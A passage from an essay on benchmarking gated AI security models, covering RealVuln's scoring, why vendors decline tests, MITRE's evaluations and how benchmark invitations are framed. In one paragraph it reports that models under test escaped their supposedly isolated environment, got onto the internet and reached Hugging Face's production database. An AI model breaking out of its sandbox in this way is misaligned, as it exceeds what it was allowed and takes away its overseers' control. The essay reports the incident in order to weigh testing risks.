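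Buyers have to choose based on such claims. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, noted that the market for code scanners is crowded and that customers struggle to separate "the marketing fluff from the enterprise-grade product". It responded by interviewing customers the vendors had put forward, who may well be the satisfied ones.

Governments act on vendors' claims too. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several large banks on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to warn them about it. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks the same week. Ovais Rehman Shah objected in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that the US regulators had left no record of the facts behind their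 warning. The banks couldn't check those facts, yet a court might later ask whether they had responded adequately.

Companies and investors reacted just as quickly. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that security shares fell after the announcement. The SANS Institute publicised a briefing that advised companies to point AI agents at their own code that week and, within 12 months, to set up a permanent team to find and fix vulnerabilities. The briefing's lead author, Gadi Evron, said the group wrote it in three days because security chiefs "needed it now, not when it was perfect".

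A benchmark score probably wouldn't have changed what the regulators did in April, because they were worried about attacks and an unnecessary warning does little harm. But a company deciding how many people to hire over the next year needs to know how many reports these models will produce and how many will be wrong. A shared test can help it estimate both.

### RealVuln

RealVuln (2026) shows both what a public benchmark can offer and how its owner's interests can influence it. Kolega.Dev, a company that sells an AI code scanner, built it from 26 small Python applications on GitHub, with about 20,000 lines of code in total. The applications' developers had made them insecure on purpose, for teaching or hacking competitions.

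Reviewers labelled 796 places in this code by hand. Of these, 676 are real vulnerabilities and 120 are traps, code that looks dangerous but is safe. The traps expose scanners that flag, for example, every database query. Amazon Web Services has since built a whole test on this idea. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* that AI models had to tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky, and that they produced many false positives.

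The first RealVuln results cover 15 scanners: three conventional scanners, ten general-purpose AI models and two AI systems specialised in security. The ten models all received the same prompt and could read files, search the code and run commands. They had to report each finding in a fixed format, with the type of flaw, file, line number and severity, so that a script could match the reports to the labels. Kolega.Dev ran the other scanners with their default settings.

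Another rule lowers a model's score in the main ranking when the model doesn't finish scanning an application. Claude Opus 4.6 finished only 19 of the 26 applications and ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished 23, although Opus did well on those it completed. This rule is reasonable if readers want to know how reliable a tool is, but it understates how good Opus is at finding flaws.

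Kolega.Dev published the labels and its reasons for them, the prompt, every scanner's raw output and the scoring script. Each score belongs to a numbered version of the test, so later corrections don't silently change old results. Anyone who disagrees with a label can challenge it in public.

Several commercial AI scanners are missing because Kolega.Dev couldn't get access to them. It has a standing public invitation for their vendors to contribute results or ask for help adding their tools. The invitation is addressed to makers of specialised scanners, though, and doesn't mention gated models.

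### How the formula picks the winner

Most benchmarks combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, called an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The tester chooses β, and with β = 1 the formula gives F1, which treats precision and recall equally. F1 is stricter than an ordinary average. A scanner that flagged everything might have 100% recall and 5% precision, which average 52.5%, but its F1 would be 9.5%. A larger β gives recall more weight. Kolega.Dev chose β = 3 for its main ranking, and since the formula squares β, recall counts nine times as much as precision.

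Kolega.Dev's own scanner had a precision of 0.388 and a recall of 0.809. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.785 and a recall of 0.498. Their F1 scores are:

- Kolega.Dev: 2 × 0.388 × 0.809 ÷ (0.388 + 0.809) = 0.524
- Sonnet 4.6: 2 × 0.785 × 0.498 ÷ (0.785 + 0.498) = 0.609

For F3, the 2 becomes a 10, and precision in the bottom line is multiplied by 9:

- Kolega.Dev: 10 × 0.388 × 0.809 ÷ (9 × 0.388 + 0.809) = 0.730
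- Sonnet 4.6: 10 × 0.785 × 0.498 ÷ (9 × 0.785 + 0.498) = 0.517

So Sonnet beats Kolega.Dev 60.9 to 52.4 on F1 but loses 51.7 to 73.0 on F3, even though both metrics are computed from the same reports. The two scanners tie when β is about 1.3, and Kolega.Dev wins at any higher value.

At these rates, Kolega.Dev's scanner would find about 547 of the 676 flaws and raise about 860 false alarms. Sonnet would find about 337 flaws and raise about 90 false alarms. Choosing Kolega.Dev's scanner over Sonnet would mean finding about 210 more flaws and reading about 770 more false alarms, nearly four for each extra flaw.

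Kolega.Dev argues that this is a good trade, since a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check and a missed flaw can lead to a data breach. DeepsecBench also favours recall, using β = 2, and Kolega.Dev's scanner would still beat Sonnet at that setting, by 66.5 to 53.7. However, Kolega.Dev both chose the formula and sells the scanner that scores highest under it.

Because Kolega.Dev published the precision and recall of every scanner, readers can redo the ranking with any β. They can also check the company's claim that specialised scanners beat general-purpose models, which beat conventional scanners, under every weighting it tried. The F1 scores in its table contradict this. Five general-purpose models score higher than Kolega.Dev's scanner, and the other specialised system scores lower than two of the three conventional tools.

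Kolega.Dev has since extended the comparison to 24 scanners. In *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, Hasan reports new top scores of 95% for Kolega Enterprise, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for GLM-5.1. These scores measure only recall, which favours Kolega.Dev even more than F3 does, and Hasan doesn't give Kolega Enterprise's precision. Hasan does disclose that the company built the benchmark and invites readers to rerun it.

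None of the nine tools Hasan names is a gated model, and the models listed in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, another public security test, are all generally available. Ubl and Dodds left even the public Fable 5 out of DeepsecBench because it declined security work. Mythos has appeared on a few other tests, including one Semgrep published in August (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 2026), but it is absent from the tests where a buyer could most easily compare it with many public models.

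### Reasons to want a better benchmark

A vendor might reasonably refuse to be ranked by a competitor. Anthropic, for example, competes directly with Kolega.Dev through Claude Security. Open data protects a vendor from a false score or a formula it dislikes, since anyone can recalculate the results, but it offers less protection from the choice of applications and labels. Kolega.Dev also had the labels while developing its scanner, an advantage Anthropic would have only if it studied the published labels.

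But Anthropic has given rivals access. Several of its Glasswing partners sell security products. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* says participants could evaluate the model for research as long as they didn't build it into anything they sold. A benchmark owner could accept the same condition.

A vendor that still objects can choose a test with a more neutral owner. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), for instance, is a university benchmark built from 25 real systems and 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay to people who report flaws. The organisations had their own reasons to check that a flaw was real before paying, so the answer key depends less on the judgement of whoever runs the benchmark.

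Another problem with public code is that models may have seen it in training. Kolega.Dev acknowledges that this is likely for its 26 applications. It argues that the traps help, since remembering that a file is insecure doesn't tell a model which parts of the file are safe. That argument holds if the model has only a vague memory. But Kolega.Dev has now published a full list of flaws, and a model that had read it could report them and avoid every trap.

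A model may have memorised the fixes to old public code, so a high score is hard to interpret, but a low score is still informative because memorisation could only have raised it. Ubl and Dodds avoid the problem by keeping their codebase secret. They point out that a model relying on memorised fixes would find nearly all of the 231 flaws in their answer key, whereas the best run found 30.7%.

Vendors can also adjust a tool until it does well on the known questions. Kolega.Dev's top recall rose from 81% with its first scanner to 95% with Kolega Enterprise, on applications whose flaws the company had labelled itself. The newer product may be that much better, or it may suit these 26 applications unusually well. Only a test on new code would show which. Kolega.Dev plans to add applications that appeared after the models' training data ends, which would also help with memorisation, but a fair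 test of its own scanner would need someone else to choose the code.

RealVuln's most serious weakness, at least for judging Mythos, is that its applications are small and contain a real flaw about every 30 lines. This inflates a scanner's precision. Suppose a scanner flags 80% of insecure functions and 1% of safe ones. In a teaching application with 100 insecure functions and 900 safe ones, it makes 80 correct reports and 9 false ones, for a precision of 90%. In a mature program with 100 insecure functions among 100,000, it still makes 80 correct reports but also 999 false ones, so its precision falls to 7%.

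RealVuln also doesn't test what most worried Anthropic when it restricted Mythos. Python largely prevents the kind of memory error behind the FreeBSD attack, and a scanner only has to report a flaw, not show that anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview's skill at building working attacks, which Cloudflare observed, would therefore not raise its RealVuln score.

Anthropic could reasonably say for this reason that RealVuln would understate Mythos's abilities, but it is a weak reason to avoid public tests, because harder ones exist. Within weeks of the launch, researchers had produced two exploit benchmarks that were hard enough for Mythos Preview, and Cheng and colleagues reported the model's results on both.

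ExploitBench comes from Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has up to 300 turns to build an attack, and a program checks which of 16 steps it has completed, with no human or AI judge. Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. No other model did this in the same harness, though one gained full control on two flaws with a proprietary harness.

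The other, ExploitGym, uses 898 patched flaws from widely used software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. A buyer who wants to secure a Python web application may still learn more from RealVuln. It makes sense to test a model on both kinds of task, since neither score can replace the other.

### Reasons not to submit at all

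Publishing a model's score on an attack benchmark doesn't help anyone attack a system. Working exploits and detailed records of how the model built them might, but a tester can withhold those and still publish the score. A high score could show criminals and hostile governments which model is worth stealing, but they almost certainly saw Anthropic's launch announcement already. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider scores too dangerous to publish, since it released the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results itself and called for more public benchmarks of this kind.

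Giving the tester access is a bigger risk. Schneier and Lie's April essay called for funded access for academic researchers, and a reader named Steve asked in a comment how much worse the danger of abuse would become "when professors are sharing it with their grad students". Every additional user adds another account that someone could steal or misuse, and a volunteer who runs a benchmark may have weaker security than a bank.

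The test run can also go wrong without any human misusing the model. In July, OpenAI tested two models on an exploit benchmark with their safeguards reduced. Ubl and Dodds report that the models found a vulnerability in their supposedly isolated environment, got onto the internet and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. RealVuln lets models run commands, and Kolega.Dev plans a fully isolated test environment for the next version. Wiz already runs its tests in containers with no internet access, which is safer, but OpenAI's attempt to isolate its models failed.

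A score on 26 teaching applications isn't worth the risk of another such break-in, so a vendor is justified in refusing access to a tester who can't contain the model. But the vendor can't refuse every test on those grounds, because it can enter a benchmark without handing the model over. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. Readers have to trust that the vendor sent everything, so the result is less independent, but it is much better than a score on a private test.

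Cost is the weakest reason for a vendor to stay away from these tests. At Kolega.Dev's prices, a pass over all 20,000 lines of RealVuln cost about $17 with Sonnet 4.6 and $27 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive tool it priced. Block paid $18 for a set of 18 runs on two small applications. The most expensive run on DeepsecBench, with Claude Opus 5, cost $128. Even if a gated model cost ten times as much, the bill would be tiny compared with the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. The main expense is preparing the answer key, which the benchmark's owner pays for. Block estimates that a useful one takes weeks of work. Tests that need a thousand attempts at each task would cost far more, but a vendor could decline those and still enter the cheap ones.

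### Should vendors have to submit?

Schneier and Lie wanted to make publishing aggregate performance figures compulsory. The best argument for compulsion is that voluntary testing produces a biased record. Vendors will enter the tests they expect to win and skip the rest, and nobody else can run the skipped tests on a gated model. Other people also bear much of the harm from a mistake, including banks and software maintainers that reorganise their work around claims they had no part in making and can't check.

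If vendors only had to publish figures, they could still choose the test. Requiring them to submit to independent benchmarks would fix that, but someone would have to decide which benchmarks count. Anyone can put a benchmark on GitHub, so if vendors had to enter them all, a competitor could demand access to a restricted model by writing a few test questions. An official list would prevent this but could go out of date quickly. One drawn up in April would have contained no exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview, and by late May there were two. A compulsory test would also give vendors a stronger incentive to train for it.

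A narrower duty seems easier to defend. Another reader of Schneier's blog, BCS, suggested borrowing from truth-in-advertising rules, so that a company that releases only some of its information bears part of the responsibility if people draw the wrong conclusions. On that principle, a vendor that says its gated model finds flaws better than other tools should have to back that claim with results from at least one test it doesn't control, with the same tasks and scoring for everyone. The vendor could choose a test with a neutral owner and, if giving the owner access to the model is too dangerous, run the model itself and let the owner check the transcripts. A vendor that makes no such comparison would owe the public much less.

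Vendors now have less excuse to say that no suitable test exists for finding flaws in source code. In June, Epoch AI knew of none that the best models hadn't saturated. DeepsecBench came out in July, and its best score is 35.6 out of 100, so a stronger model would have plenty of room to stand out. Vercel sells a service for running these models, but it offers models from many developers, so it has less reason than Kolega.Dev to want a particular one to win. Ubl and Dodds have said they will add security-enabled versions of Anthropic's top model when they can get them.

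## What an invitation and the response to it can show

A published invitation to a benchmark shows that someone offered to test a model, when they offered, and on what terms. If the terms were fair, the vendor can't explain a missing score by saying that nobody asked. The invitation doesn't show how good the model is, because a maintainer can send the same one to the makers of an excellent model and a poor one.

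Anthropic could still say so about RealVuln and DeepsecBench, since neither has publicly invited the makers of gated models to enter. Sometimes a vendor approaches the evaluator instead, as Anthropic did with the security company XBOW. That shows the vendor wanted that test, but it doesn't show how the vendor would answer an evaluator it hadn't chosen.

### Four possible replies

A vendor may accept, decline and give reasons, decline without giving any, or not answer at all.

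Accepting an invitation is a sign of confidence. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) describes entering a well-known security test as "a kind of vote of confidence in the company's own product", because vendors know beforehand what the test will involve. The same would hold for RealVuln, which a vendor can run in private before it replies. With a secret test such as DeepsecBench, the vendor has to guess its score, so its answer is weaker evidence of how the model would do. Acceptance also means little if the vendor can see the result before deciding whether to allow its publication. Once a score is public, it is much better evidence about the model than the vendor's willingness to take part.

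If a vendor gives reasons for refusing, outsiders can check some of them. If it says that the tester can't isolate the model safely, other people can examine the tester's set-up, and the maintainer can improve it and ask again. A vendor that then raises a different objection probably had another reason all along. Other reasons are impossible to check, such as the claim that its engineers are busy, which any company can make at any time.

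A refusal without reasons at least confirms that the vendor received and considered the invitation. The vendor may have seen a poor score in a private run, or its lawyers may have advised it to say as little as possible. Large companies seldom explain such decisions, so readers can infer almost nothing from the lack of an explanation.

A lack of response is the hardest outcome to interpret. The message may be in a press office's inbox or waiting for a security review. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos but never received access, so a request can evidently get lost even after both sides have agreed. A maintainer can fairly report only the date of the request and that no reply had come by a later date.

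### The argument that silence is bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that buyers should read much more into silence than this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) reviews the research that followed. The argument is called unravelling because sellers break their silence one at a time, starting with the best.

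Suppose five vendors have models that would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on some test. Each vendor knows its own score. Buyers know the five scores but not which vendor has which, so if nobody publishes, they value every model at the average, 50. This undervalues the models that would score 70 and 90, so their vendors publish. The three unpublished scores now average 30, so the vendor with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the vendor with 30 publishes. Only the vendor with 10 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway.

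If this argument applied fully to gated models, a vendor that declined a fair test would be admitting that its model was the worst on the market. Dranove and Jin list eight conditions that the result depends on, and gated security models meet few of them:

| Condition | Does it hold for gated security models? |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, clear dimension | No. Precision, recall and exploit writing can each produce a different ranking |
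| Sellers know their own quality and buyers don't | Partly. Vendors can run public tests privately, but not secret ones |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. The bill is small, but giving a tester access is a security risk |
| Competing sellers don't act strategically towards one another | Doubtful. Only a few companies have the strongest models |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Doubtful. Many have no use for better exploit writing |
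| Buyers all want the same thing | No. A large team can put up with more false alarms than a volunteer |
| Buyers have realistic expectations of products without a score | Only if they know that the vendor had the chance to get one |
| Everyone knows how quality varies across the market | Roughly, from the scores of public models |

Fewer vendors publish when disclosure has a cost. In the example, suppose that publishing costs a vendor as much as it would gain from a 25-point rise in buyers' estimates. The vendor with 90 still publishes. So does the vendor with 70, because buyers would otherwise assume its model scored 40, the average of the remaining four. The vendor with 50 stays silent because publishing would raise buyers' estimate by only 20 points, from the remaining three vendors' average of 30. The two vendors below it stay silent too. Buyers can conclude that a silent model isn't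 among the best, but they can no longer tell a mediocre one from a terrible one.

Even that conclusion is doubtful for gated models. The example assumes that testing has the same downside for every vendor. For gated models, the main downside is the security risk of giving a tester access, and that risk grows with the model's skill at attacking systems. The vendor with the strongest model may therefore have the best reason to refuse, which is the opposite of what the unravelling argument predicts.

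A vendor may also have little to gain from a good score. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that good sellers don't benefit from disclosure when they can't serve more customers, which may be why some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to embrace public report cards. Anthropic was in a similar position in spring 2026. More organisations wanted Mythos Preview than could get it, so a high RealVuln score would mostly have increased the number of organisations waiting for access.

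Competition can also discourage disclosure. When two companies dominate a market, publishing results may help buyers compare them and push prices down. Both companies may therefore prefer to leave buyers unsure, and the theory predicts this even when disclosure is free.

### Silence in real markets

In practice, sellers often keep quiet, and buyers often accept it. Dranove and Jin cite a study of salad dressing by the economist Alan Mathios. Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory, many makers of fattier dressings left the fat content off the bottle. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had been as suspicious as the theory assumes, they would already have treated every unlabelled bottle as one of the fattiest, and the labels wouldn't have put them off.

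Quality reporting by American health insurers is a closer parallel to benchmarks, because an outside body collected and published the results. Ginger Zhe Jin found that only about half of health maintenance organisations, a type of insurer, voluntarily disclosed their quality through the National Committee for Quality Assurance. Some had their quality measured and then told the committee not to publish the figures. They had already done the work, so cost can't have been their main reason. Jin concluded that insurers probably used disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors.

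In later work with Alan Sorensen, Jin compared the quality of insurers that allowed publication with that of insurers that didn't. Those that allowed it were better on average, but the two groups overlapped. A customer who avoided every insurer that didn't would have done slightly better than chance, but would have passed over some that were better than some of the published ones. If AI vendors behave similarly, a missing score is a reason for mild doubt about a model.

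Taking part isn't always a good sign either. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He blamed TRUSTe for issuing certificates without much checking. An easy benchmark could attract weak vendors in the same way, since they have the most to gain from a respectable-looking result.

None of these markets shows directly whether buyers are too trusting, because sellers may have had costs or motives that researchers couldn't see. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) removed most of those complications with a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the other player, the receiver, or stay silent, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high,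 and receivers earned more when it was accurate. The researchers also asked players what they expected the other side to do.

Showing or hiding a number cost senders nothing, so by the unravelling argument they should have revealed every number except perhaps a 1. Instead, they showed only the favourable ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, at least until they had received repeated feedback on their guesses.

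If senders show every 4 and 5 and hide every 1, 2 and 3, the hidden numbers average 2. A receiver who guesses 3, the middle of the whole range, overestimates any sender holding a 1 or a 2, so those senders benefit from staying silent. The figures are illustrative, but buyers of security software can easily make the same mistake. They also rarely get feedback that would correct it, because nobody tells them afterwards how an untested model would have scored.

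The players had one advantage over those buyers because nobody in the game had an innocent reason to hide a 5. Someone reading a benchmark's list of absent models has to be more suspicious than the typical receiver, but also has to allow for innocent reasons for a model's absence, which the experiment deliberately left out.

### How much a refusal should change the estimate

Probability theory provides a way to balance the two. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a buyer thinks a gated model has a 60% chance of coming first on a benchmark, and the vendor declines to enter. The buyer now has to ask how often vendors decline when their model would win, and how often they decline when it wouldn't.

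Suppose vendors with a winning model decline 70% of the time, because of security worries, legal delays and lack of interest, and other vendors decline 90% of the time. If 60 of 100 vendors have a winning model, 42 of those 60 decline, as do 36 of the other 40. Vendors with a winning model therefore make up 42 of the 78 refusals, so a refusal lowers the buyer's estimate by only six points, from 60% to about 54%.

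Now suppose the maintainer offers terms that remove most of the innocent reasons for declining, so that vendors with a winning model decline only 20% of the time and the others 80%. The first group then produces 12 refusals and the second 32, so the estimate drops to 12 out of 44, or about 27%. The table also shows what the buyer should conclude if the vendor accepts, before seeing any score.

| Terms of the invitation | Winning models: vendor declines | Other models: vendor declines | Chance of a winning model after a refusal | Chance after an acceptance |
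|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many innocent reasons remain | 70% | 90% | 54% | 82% |
| Most innocent reasons removed | 20% | 80% | 27% | 86% |

How much a refusal reveals depends on the ratio between two rates: how often vendors decline when their model would do badly on the test, and how often they decline when it would do well. If both rates are 95%, a refusal is no evidence that the model would do badly. A long list of absent companies may just mean that the terms are bad, so it doesn't prove that they are all afraid of the test.

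Silence is even weaker evidence if the maintainer can't be sure the invitation arrived. Suppose the vendors are offered the better terms again, but half of all invitations never reach anyone who can decide, and vendors who don't want to take part don't reply. Of the 60 vendors with a winning model, 30 never see the invitation and 6 ignore it. Of the other 40, 20 never see it and 16 ignore it. That gives 36 silent vendors in each group, so silence lowers the estimated chance that a vendor has a winning model from 60% to 50%, whereas a confirmed refusal would lower it to 27%.

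What a buyer should conclude from a refusal also depends on earlier evidence. A buyer who starts out 90% confident should still be about 69% confident after a refusal on the better terms. In May, Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models on two public benchmarks for exploit writing, so a refusal to enter a third shouldn't have worried anyone much. There was less evidence about its ability to find flaws in source code, so a refusal there would have deserved more weight.

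Several refusals from one vendor don't necessarily reveal more than a single refusal. If the vendor has a policy against tests run by competitors, buyers learn nothing from its fifth refusal to a competitor that they didn't learn from the first. They would learn more if it refused five testers with different owners, each of whom had addressed its previous objections.

The weak point of the calculation is the refusal rates, which a buyer has to guess. Security vendors have publicly accepted or declined one well-known test for years, which gives some basis for the guess.

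### The withdrawals from MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, a US non-profit, tests security products each year in its ATT&CK Evaluations. The main evaluation covers endpoint detection and response tools, which monitor an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. MITRE announces beforehand which real attackers it will imitate, carries out their known techniques on a test network and records what each product detects. Vendors choose whether to enter and can adjust their products during the test. Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

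Three of the companies missing in 2025 had been among the test's most prominent participants. Microsoft withdrew on 13 June. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, praised MITRE and said that withdrawing would let Microsoft concentrate on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks withdrew on 12 September, with similar explanations about where they wanted their engineers to work. All three companies gave reasons for declining that an outsider could not verify.

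These companies' records make it hard to believe that they knew they would do badly, as the simplest version of the unravelling argument implies. SentinelOne had reported 108 of 109 possible detections in 2022. Palo Alto Networks pointed out in its withdrawal notice that it had achieved 100% detection in the previous two rounds. In December 2024, Microsoft was still using its result to advertise its product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

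MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told the magazine he agreed that taking part takes a lot of vendors' time and staff. He conceded that MITRE, which tries to make the test harder each year, may have gone too far in 2025. A yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, added that in 2024 MITRE began counting the alerts each product raised, and that it included cloud systems in the 2025 test, which was new territory for vendors.

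A harder test gives even a very good vendor a reason to stay away. Palo Alto Networks could already advertise two perfect results. A third would have added little, while anything lower would have given its competitors something to use in their marketing. Dranove and Jin make the general point that a seller that measures well today may avoid committing to disclosure because its next result could be worse. So the company may have feared a lower score even if its product wasn't weak.

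Few observers took the withdrawals as proof of weakness. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* attributed them to companies' own priorities, market conditions and changes in the threats they face. Others blamed the test. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, thought it had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of real improvements. CrowdStrike took part that year, so he was not defending its absence. *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* (Chelmo, 2026), written for the security company Exabeam, called the smaller field a loss for both customers and vendors.

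Techzine concluded that weaker participants had left too. In 2024, two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps, but in 2025 the average detection rate was almost 100%. The absent companies were therefore a mix of strong and weak vendors, as the silent health insurers had been a mix, and a buyer couldn't tell from a vendor's absence alone which kind it was.

The vendors that stayed also differed in quality, despite their similar headline scores. Sophos and CrowdStrike both had 100% detection, but Forrester reported that CrowdStrike raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario while Sophos raised hundreds. Sophos was also one of three vendors whose products blocked harmless activity in a test for false positives. MITRE publishes the results without ranking vendors, so each vendor can choose which figure to promote. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned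 that a company boasting of 100% had probably shown only part of its results, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a competition.

MITRE responded to the withdrawals by promising to bring back the vendor forum and making more dialogue with vendors and practitioners one of its principles for 2026. In February it set up an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme. At least one smaller company, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would enter the next round.

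Palo Alto Networks, meanwhile, had joined a different test, PIVOT, run by the British company SE Labs. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, also lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos as participants. The testers began imitating well-known attack groups in July 2026, and SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. Poireault doesn't name Microsoft or SentinelOne as participants, though other companies may have joined without announcing it.

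Palo Alto Networks had therefore objected to one test, or to its cost, and buyers who decided in September 2025 that it was avoiding independent testing were wrong. When an AI company declines a test, it is worth checking whether it has accepted others. Anthropic let the ExploitBench researchers verify its results, so if it declined RealVuln, the most likely reason would be something about RealVuln or its owner.

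### Writing an invitation that is hard to misread

A maintainer can make a vendor's response to an invitation easier to interpret by removing as many innocent reasons for refusing as possible and recording what happens.

The maintainer should first make sure that the invitation reaches the right person. It should go to someone at the vendor with authority over outside testing, name the person at the benchmark who will answer questions, and ask for an acknowledgement. In the example above, delivery alone accounts for the difference between estimates of 50% and 27%.

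The maintainer should offer to cover the costs. For a test like RealVuln, the computing bill is so small that this is mostly a courtesy, and staff time is the bigger obstacle, as the MITRE withdrawals suggest. The maintainer can state in the invitation how many hours the vendor's engineers will need to spend, and can keep that number low by doing the set-up. Paying the bill also protects the evaluator's independence. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a motive to rate generously to win the next contract.

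Promises of confidentiality deal with another group of objections. They should cover the model's outputs, any unpatched flaws it finds and anything the vendor reveals about how the model works, but not the existence of the invitation or the vendor's final answer. If the maintainer plans to publish those, they have to say so in the invitation, or the vendor may reasonably feel tricked.

Vendors also need a chance to correct mistakes before publication, because tests do go wrong. MITRE dropped one of its protection tests in 2025 after distinguishing an attacker's actions from an administrator's legitimate ones proved too hard. Two weeks might be enough for a vendor to examine its results and point to specific errors. The maintainer should publish any correction with the reason for it and apply it to every other tool. A vendor shouldn't be able to use this period to withdraw just because it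 dislikes its score.

If an invitation has a deadline, the maintainer can report that the developer didn't respond by then. The deadline has to leave enough time for a legal and security review, so a month is probably the minimum for a gated model. It also shouldn't fall in the middle of a product launch or an emergency.

Finally, the maintainer should keep a public log of whom it asked, for which model and under which version of the terms, with the date and wording of any reply. An entry such as "asked on 1 March, acknowledged on 4 March, declined on 28 March, no reason given" is fair to both sides, whereas "refused to be tested" leaves out the details a reader needs to judge the refusal. The log should also list the vendors that accepted and those the maintainer never approached. A VoxEU column about disclosure research argued that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound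 of silence", and a log would do that for benchmarks with almost no effort. Over several years, it would also show how often vendors decline and why, which would replace some of the guesswork in the calculation above.

SE Labs first ran PIVOT as a private pilot, which MITRE's critics might have welcomed. Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro took part, and SE Labs used their feedback to revise the test before the public round, in which it will release every vendor's full results. A private pilot lets vendors find out whether a test is competent without risking their reputations. It also lets them see whether they are likely to win and adjust their products, so the public round needs new tasks. A maintainer who lets vendors comment on a test also has to be careful that they don't end up designing it.

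### Standing invitations and single requests

A standing invitation treats all vendors alike, so nobody can complain that the maintainer singled out one company to embarrass it. A vendor that isn't ready now can also enter later. But the invitation has no deadline and isn't addressed to anyone in particular. A vendor that hasn't responded may never have read it, so its silence is evidence of almost nothing. A vendor can also wait until it has a model that is sure to do well, which makes its eventual acceptance less impressive.

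The US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a standing invitation to AI developers on 24 July 2026. Under NIST's (2026) plan for its AI Technology Evaluation, anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model, and developers can send requests to a published email address. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, on data it keeps secret, and puts each model's name and scores on a public leaderboard. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. These terms address several objections a vendor might have to testing by a volunteer or a competitor.

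Yet the absence of Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber from that leaderboard would currently show nothing. The programme started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, none of which concerns computer security. It launched with results from one model and will accept only "a very limited number" more in its first phase. Most vendors therefore couldn't take part even if they wanted to, and a standing invitation counts as an offer to everyone only if the maintainer can honour it.

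A single request is better evidence when the vendor refuses or doesn't reply, because it has a date, a recipient and a deadline. It can also name a specific model, so the vendor can't wait for the next one. But it can look like a stunt, particularly if the benchmark's maintainer sells a competing product and publishes the request before the vendor has had time to answer.

Standing terms and direct requests work best together. A maintainer can publish terms that apply to everyone, then send each vendor of a gated model a dated request under those terms whenever a new version comes out. RealVuln already has part of this in place. To complete it, Kolega.Dev would need to extend its invitation to gated models, write to Anthropic and OpenAI, and log their answers. It could probably do all of that in a week.

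## How outside evaluators obtain access

A maintainer can seek access in other ways while waiting for a reply to an invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI take applications for some of their gated models, and Anthropic sells a product that runs on one. Vendors also approach evaluators they trust, and they give government institutes and a few specialist organisations deeper access than any customer gets. Deeper access is generally available to fewer people.

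### Research programmes

Both companies run programmes for outside researchers, but these don't include gated models. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, people who work on AI safety and alignment can apply for free credits, normally $1,000, to use the company's standard models. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to rejected applicants. It keeps nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are separate from the programme.

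OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a similar offer of up to $1,000 in credits for publicly available models. Applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, so hobbyists who build benchmarks can't apply. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and expects to issue the credits four to six weeks after each round. A researcher who applied at the start of October would probably get them in January or February.

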